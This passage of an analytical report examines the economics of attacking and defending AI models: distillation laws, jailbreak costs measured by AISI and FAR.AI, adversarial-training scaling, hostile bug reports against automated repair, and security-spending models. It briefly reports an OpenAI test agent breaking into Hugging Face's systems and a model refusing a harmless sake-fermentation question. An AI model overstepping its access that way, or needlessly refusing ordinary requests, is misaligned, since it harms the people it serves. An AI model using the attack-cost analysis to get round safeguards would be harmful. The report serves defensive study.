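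Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but this is unconfirmed. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Huizenga also offered the text in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, apparently the defence bill.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list, Entity List votes and possible sanctions | Still a proposal in mid-November 2026 |
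| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary guidance on preventing distillation | House bill made public in October 2026 |
| Extension of the 2015 information-sharing act | Legal protection for sharing through 2035 | In the House defence bill |
| Entity List action over distillation | Restrictions on purchases from American suppliers | None as of October 2026 |

The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. It would have the standards institute NIST write voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing between open models. That definition might be more valuable than the guidance, because both companies and courts could use it.

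The executive branch has issued warnings but few penalties. 虎嗅网 reports that a White House memorandum called foreign adversarial distillation a national security threat. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that, as of October, the government had neither put any company on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it.

新智元 reports that in November OpenAI backed the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a third bill in Congress that is probably the AI Overwatch Act. These bills concern hardware exports, not queries. *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) likewise describes the effort as an attempt to restrict China's access to AI chips.

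This makes some economic sense, because more expensive chips make it harder for a copier to compensate for poor data with more reinforcement learning. But they also raise costs for Chinese developers who have never copied anything, which also benefits OpenAI.

### Why enforcement is weak across borders

An American court can order a foreign developer to pay, but collecting the money is difficult if the developer has no property in the United States and its home courts won't cooperate. Prosecutors likewise have difficulty arresting suspects who never travel abroad. Reseller proxies make enforcement harder still, because the provider may be able to identify only the proxy.

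Entity List restrictions don't necessarily stop a company either. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is on the list, yet the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that it had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Retaliation could affect American companies outside the dispute.

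Martindale also points out that developers can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct querying. A company that buys saved answers from an app's owner may never open an account with the provider. The proposed theft act defines extraction in terms of querying a model, so it might not apply to the buyer.

Penalties work best when the offender needs something the United States or its allies control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes a similar argument about choosing the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A copier that wants American customers, investors or chips has much more to lose from sanctions than one that sells only at home and has its own chip supply.

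### The case against new rules

The proposed theft act would let private companies decide much of what counts as an attack. Extraction would include breaking a provider's terms if those terms specifically forbid using answers to develop or improve another model. A provider could therefore widen the offence by rewriting its terms. The penalties could also reach beyond China and Russia, because the definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A university group in Toronto would technically qualify if it trained a small research model on answers from a provider whose terms forbid that use.

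Officials could infer the purpose of queries from their volume, coordination, timing and focus on particular abilities, but researchers running benchmarks produce many of the same patterns. The bill excludes authorised training, which protects researchers who get permission but not those whose work the provider dislikes.

Such rules could also protect established companies from cheaper competitors. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. It also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If such a model disappeared, a business that spends $300,000 a year running it and would have to pay $1 million for a closed one would spend an extra $700,000 a year.

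Supporters reply that nobody will pay for expensive research if competitors can copy the results cheaply. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind while spending 5% to 10% as much. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip controls. Both arguments depend on how much copying contributes to a rival's model, which nobody outside the companies has measured. On this evidence, light penalties for using false identities would be easier to justify than a ban on models suspected of learning from another company's model.

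American developers are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on other people's work. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught and notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing developers for using their work without permission or payment. Developers can argue that copying their models is different, since a copier has usually agreed to terms that forbid it and wants to build a direct substitute. But many writers and artists say that AI products compete with them too, and some of their websites prohibited automated copying. Congress could more easily defend a rule that protected both a newspaper's archive and a model's answers.

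### Protecting good-faith testers

Stricter enforcement could also deter people who probe models to make them safer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments by providers. They would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and they would protect the same researchers from account suspension (a technical safe harbour).

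Researchers need both a promise not to sue and continued access to their accounts, because a company could otherwise cut them off halfway through a study or sue them later. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't bind companies, and it may not cover research into harmful answers that involves no security flaw.

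Attackers may pose as researchers. Providers can limit this by asking testers to register, label their traffic and report what they find. But a provider that chooses its own testers can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who gets access, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeals process.

Providers could share these approvals as well as warnings about attackers. If vetting a researcher costs $20, four providers doing it separately spend $80. One independent check that all four accept would cost $20, and the researcher would have to prove their identity only once.

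## Can defensive spending keep up with cheap attacks?

A provider's defences keep up if they make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to most attackers, and if they cost less than the damage they prevent. The provider doesn't have to match attackers' spending.

Suppose 1,000 people consider running the attack in the running example this year, with its 10,000 queries at one cent each. Success is worth $500 to 900 of them, $4,000 to another 90 and $1 million to the last ten. If they all decide on price alone, the number who go ahead depends on what accounts cost and how long they last:

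| Accounts | Cost of the attack | People who still attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 cents each, lasting 20 queries | $230 | 1,000 |
| $5 each, lasting 20 queries | $2,600 | 100 |
| $5 each, lasting 10 queries | $5,100 | 10 |

In the example, stopping the 90 attacks by closing accounts after 10 queries instead of 20 costs the provider another $10,000 a day in mistakes, or $3.65 million a year. That is about $40,600 for each attack prevented, which is worth spending if each attack would have done $100,000 of damage but not if it would have done $10,000. The price of accounts won't stop the last ten attacks. If accounts cost $5 and last 20 queries, an attack would have to take almost 4 million queries before it cost $1 million.

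### What favours the attacker

An attacker can automate the attempts, and only one has to work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute sending thousands of automated prompts to one system until it gave them a recipe it should have refused. An attacker can then reuse a successful method, and published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, found that the two models stopped nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise. Most of the attacks that still worked adjusted to the model's replies.

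Defending a system can cost much more than attacking it. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) studied not a public model endpoint but a system in which a language model reads bug reports from the public and writes the fixes. A hostile report cost about $0.0003 to write and $0.003 to check. Of the 51 hostile reports they submitted, 90% produced the change the attacker wanted. The best filter applied before the repair blocked 47%, and checks afterwards, which often needed a person, worked in 58% of cases.

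Despite that tenfold difference, a project that receives 1,000 reports a day could check them all for $3. The bigger problem is that the checks add almost nothing to the attacker's bill. If the two kinds of check fail independently, about one hostile report in five succeeds, so the attacker needs about five reports on average, which cost 0.15 cents in total.

A model provider is in a better position than a public bug tracker because it can charge for each query and close a user's account, while the tracker accepts reports free of charge. At 2.8 cents, one query to a leading model costs over 90 times as much as one of those reports.

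### What happens when both sides add computing power?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the returns on attack and defence. They tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). In most tests, the models sorted text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Three automated attacks added text to make the model choose the wrong category. One added random text, and the other two searched for text that worked.

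The researchers defended the model with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Making the model bigger without this training improved resistance much less reliably. The largest Pythia model resisted attacks on film reviews far better than the smallest, but a fiftyfold increase in size made one model easier to fool on spam.

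Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. Roughly,

*A* ∝ *D*ᵏ

where *A* is the computation for attacking one example and *D* is the total spent on adversarial training. For every model size they studied, *k* was below 1, so the attacker gained more than the defender from each doubling. If *k* were 0.5, to take an invented value, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs, and 100 times as much to raise them tenfold.

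The defender can still spend less in total than its attackers, because it spends *D* once and they spend *A* on every example. In one spam test, adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%, using 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training. Each attack example used 0.0001%, so the defence took about as much computation as ten attacks. A provider with thousands of attackers should find that worthwhile, even though the next round of training will achieve less for the same computation.

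Larger models also narrowed the attacker's advantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model might eventually take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers also tested only one defence, without separate filters or account bans. None of the models reliably resisted one type of attack that was unlike those used in training.

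Adam Gleave, one of the study's authors and head of FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, has since become more optimistic. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says he spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would win, but now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. An attacker can fool a spam filter by causing a single error, but getting detailed help with a weapon requires the model to comply for thousands of tokens without refusing or any monitor flagging the exchange.

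Gleave makes an exception for requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, which are common in cybersecurity. His view is also a judgement about what the best techniques can do, and not every provider uses them.

### How long does an expert need?

Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this as a 40-fold increase for requests about biological misuse.

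The increase is real, but the comparison overstates it because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The increase also didn't extend to every harmful subject. One model took about 5 hours to break on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies credits the increase to targeted spending by developers rather than to smarter models. In a public contest, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks. A provider therefore can't expect its next model to be much safer unless it pays separately for safety work.

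| Model and subject | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, biology | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Model released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours | AISI |
| Best closed models, mid-2026 | Weeks | FAR.AI |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 | A few hours at most | FAR.AI |

The GPT-5.5 figure is from 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours.

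At an assumed $50 an hour, the 6 hours of expert time in 2026 cost $300, which would deter none of the 1,000 people in the opening example. Three 40-hour weeks would cost $6,000 and deter all but ten of them. Few people can do this work, so most attackers would also have to hire someone or learn. The similar figures for 2025 (7 hours) and 2026 don't show that progress has stopped, because cybersecurity is harder to protect than biology and AISI's methods have improved too.

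FAR.AI's cost figures vary even more between providers. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. When an expert chose the combinations of techniques, the share that became universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. On the other two models, the expert's combinations also failed.

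The $14,000 figure applies only to fixed attacks, since FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. That probably explains why AISI could break versions of GPT-5.6 within hours when FAR.AI couldn't break the released model at all, though OpenAI had also fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported. The $58 figure, by contrast, is too low for an attacker who doesn't already have FAR.AI's tools, because it leaves out *F*, the cost of preparation.

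The companies' own figures also suggest slow improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 attempts on average to succeed, instead of 2.4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

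### How much should a provider spend?

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A company that spends nothing extra has a probability *v* of a breach that would cost it *L*, so its expected loss is *v* × *L*. Spending *z* lowers the probability, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In one of the two classes of breach function they studied, the probability becomes

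*v* / (*αz* + 1)ᵝ

where *α* and *β* describe how well the spending works. The company should stop when another dollar of spending reduces its expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose the expected loss is $1 million, *β* is 1 and the first $250,000 halves the risk:

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
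| $500,000 | $333,000 | $833,000 |

The best choice is to spend $250,000, a quarter of the expected loss, and accept the remaining risk. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both classes of breach probability function they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The provider in the running example spends $20,000 a day on screening and mistakes, or $7.3 million a year. By this rule, that makes sense only if the provider would otherwise expect to lose at least $20 million a year. Few chatbot providers face that much risk, but a leading one might.

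The rule assumes that returns diminish smoothly, which may not hold when attackers respond to prices. If success is worth $4,000 to every attacker, raising the cost of an attack from $2,600 to $3,900 deters nobody, but raising it above $4,000 deters them all. If a provider had to spend $900,000 to prevent any of an expected $1 million loss, and that sum would prevent all of it, it should spend 90% of the expected loss. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that even under Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions, some breach functions justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss.

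The model also needs a known value for *L*. Before June 2026, few people would have included an 18-day worldwide suspension in the cost of a narrow jailbreak. F5's *Adversarial Tales* notes Anthropic's objection that every deployed model has jailbreaks of this kind, so a single one shouldn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic may well be right, but providers budgeting for safeguards now have to allow for the chance that a government will disagree.

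Finally, companies usually count only their own losses. In the earlier example of two providers, attackers did $3 million of damage, including $800,000 to the providers themselves. The 37% limit allows about $294,000 of spending if it is applied only to the providers' losses, and $1.1 million if it is applied to all the damage.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm even though they ignore most security advice. They argued that an attack on a large population has to make money on average, counting the failures. Sensible criminals avoid an attack that loses money overall, even if it occasionally earns a fortune.

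Suppose that a fraud using a jailbroken model earns $50,000 for one person in 100 and nothing for the rest, and nobody can tell beforehand who will succeed. Each person then earns $500 on average, before paying for the jailbreak. If the jailbreak costs $2,600, the average person loses $2,100. With 26-cent accounts the jailbreak costs $230, and the average person makes a profit of $270.

Providers can prevent an attack by making it unprofitable, even if it remains possible. But a small fall in the price of attacking could bring many attackers at once. Attacks may be rare in a given year only because they cost slightly more than they earn.

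The argument works best for attackers who want money and lose their own when they fail. They can reduce those failures by testing a jailbreak on a few questions before building a fraud around it. Other attackers don't care about average profit. A terrorist group, for example, may accept a hundred expensive failures for one success. Gleave cites Cambridge researchers who found that Boko Haram had used language models to work on explosives and had trained its members to jailbreak them.

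### Open-weight models limit the price of a jailbreak

A prober who can't get an answer from a closed model may get one from an open-weight model. The most that a rational prober will pay to break the closed model is therefore

value with the closed model − (value with the open model − cost of using the open model)

Suppose a criminal could earn $10,000 with a jailbroken closed model and $8,000 with an open-weight one that costs $200 to set up and run. The open model would leave a profit of $7,800, so breaking the closed model is worth at most $2,200. The $2,600 attack in the running example would then cost more than it is worth, although it looks profitable on its own.

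The capability gap between open-weight and closed models has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. F5 Labs (2026) scored GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 for general capability but gave it 46.58 for security, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model.

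A jailbreak of today's best model also loses its advantage once open-weight models catch up, after 4 to 7 months. If the better model earns a criminal an extra $1,000 a month, that advantage is worth $4,000 to $7,000. Someone who needs the best model right now, perhaps to find a flaw that weaker models miss, will pay much more.

This makes closed models easier to defend but does little to protect victims, because a criminal who gives up on a closed model may commit the same fraud with an open one. Honest users also switch to open models. Gleave says that after an OpenAI test agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigators had to use an open-weight model to analyse the attack because closed ones refused to help.

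Developers of open-weight models could make them less useful to attackers by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October that this worked well on open-weight protein models, although further training might undo it. If the method spread, fewer attackers would have a good alternative to closed models, and some would be willing to pay more to break one. Closed providers might then need to spend more on defence, even though the public was safer.

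### Which changes tip the balance?

The running example shows which prices a provider should worry about:

| Change | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | $2,600 |
| Queries become 90% cheaper | $2,510 |
| Better automation cuts the number of queries to a tenth | $260 |
| Accounts cost 26 cents instead of $5 | $230 |
| Accounts last 670 queries instead of 20 | $175 |
| Better safeguards require ten times as many queries | $26,000 |

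Cheaper computation barely reduces this attacker's costs, but better attack software, cheap accounts and slow detection each cut them by at least 90%. Improvements to the model can make up for weak account checks. If safeguards force the attacker to send ten times as many queries and accounts cost 26 cents each, the attack costs $2,300, close to the original cost.

Gleave suggests asking customers to deposit $500 before they can use the newest models. Banned customers would lose whatever they hadn't spent. In the running example the attacker needs 500 accounts, so the bill rises to about $252,500. If accounts last 670 queries, the bill rises only to about $7,500. An honest customer who would have spent the $500 anyway loses nothing, but many students couldn't pay it, and every mistaken ban could cost someone up to $500.

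Cheaper screening helps indirectly, because the provider can spend the savings on being stricter. If *s* falls by 90%, which is less than the saving Cunningham and colleagues achieved with their probe, the daily cost of screening in the example drops from $10,000 to $1,000. The provider can then accept twice as many mistakes and close accounts after 10 queries instead of 20. This raises its daily spending from $20,000 to $21,000 and the cost of the attack from $2,600 to $5,100. Much of the burden falls on honest customers, who face twice as many wrongful blocks.

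Providers can also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Retraining a separate filter is much cheaper and faster than retraining the model, so some companies now close a jailbreak soon after they find it. In the running example, each answer costs the attacker $2.60 if the jailbreak yields 1,000 answers, but $52 if the provider closes it after 50. An attacker can keep the jailbreak open longer by using it rarely, but that also limits the damage.

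Jailbreaks become more valuable as models become more capable. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. If the value of a jailbreak rose at the same pace, one worth $4,000 today would be worth more than $5,100 in less than three months, and the stricter setting would no longer deter the attacker. The value may rise more slowly than task length, but a provider that raises the cost of an attack only once will eventually stop deterring attackers.

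### Forbidden answers

The best closed providers can probably keep up with ordinary criminals in a few well-protected subjects. Biology is the easiest of these because the provider can refuse far more requests than it needs to without losing many customers. Gleave says Fable 5 sent him to a weaker model when he asked how sake is fermented. This is annoying for users, but few people pay for a frontier model to ask such questions.

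The same approach would cost far more in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look like the programming work that brings in much of the revenue. Suppose biology brings in $1 million a month and programming $100 million. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests in each, and every blocked request loses its revenue, the mistakes cost $10,000 a month in biology and $1 million a month in programming. Defenders therefore need much more accurate filters for programming, or checks on who is asking.

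Defensive spending by providers hasn't kept up with what a state or a determined terrorist group could do. AISI has broken every system it tested, and a government can easily afford a few weeks of expert time. Deterring most attackers isn't enough when a single success could kill many people. Defences can still delay these attackers and give investigators more chances to notice them.

### Copying

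A rival developer will pay far more than a criminal. The low estimate for 16 million exchanges with Claude was $528,000, and that price would have to rise almost 200-fold to reach $100 million. Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99% applies to reasoning traces, so providers may be able to make those too expensive. There is no comparable result for ordinary answers. Account bans haven't restored much control over who has access. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, yet Gleave says "everyone I know in China has a Claude account."

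A university or start-up can train on an open-weight model's answers instead of a closed model's, so even a modest increase in the closed provider's prices may drive it away. The companies accused of large-scale copying make some of the best open-weight models themselves, so they gain little from training on each other's.

Against them, it makes more sense to judge defences by how long they delay a copy. Suppose a new model brings its developer an extra $10 million a month while nobody can match it. Delaying a copy by two months is worth $20 million, even if the copier eventually gets everything it wanted. A defence that costs $5 million and achieves that delay would pay for itself even if it deterred nobody.

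### Inflated bills

Providers are in their strongest position against attacks that waste computation, because the attacker earns nothing from the waste and the provider can cap each account's usage. A free tier remains vulnerable if a new account costs less than the computation it wastes, but the provider can shrink the free allowance until the attack becomes pointless.

A business with a free public chatbot can usually only limit its own losses, because *a* and *c* are both zero for an attacker who needs no account and pays nothing per query.

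Willison describes a small case in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal its secrets. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval still spent $500 on tokens, about 8 cents an attempt, and Google suspended his account because of all the incoming email.

A small model could have screened the messages first. At the sample price for GPT-6 Luna, checking all 6,000 would have cost $2.10. If it had discarded 90% of them, the total bill would have been about $52. Screening wouldn't have saved his Google account. A real business would also have to make sure the small model didn't discard messages from customers.

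### Large providers and small deployers

Large providers can spread the fixed cost of a defence over many requests. Suppose a good system costs $10 million a year to build and maintain. A provider with 100 million requests a day would pay less than 0.03 cents per request, while a business with a million requests a year would pay $10 per request.

Many of the weaknesses that remain in large providers' models are therefore a matter of priorities. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against in their products. More spending can't fix these weaknesses immediately, though. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

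A small deployer has to rely mostly on its provider's defences, so its choice of model matters more than anything it could build itself. But a provider's safeguards against weapons and malware won't enforce a shop's refund policy. The shop can do that in its ordinary payment software. If the software refuses any refund above the original purchase price, a visitor who persuades the chatbot to promise $10,000 still won't receive it, however many attempts they make.

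Volunteer software projects can protect automated repair in a similar way. In one option that Przymus and colleagues describe, the system acts only on reports from trusted contributors. An attacker would then have to earn that trust, which costs far more than $0.0003. The project would also have to handle newcomers' reports by hand, and some of those reports will describe real bugs.
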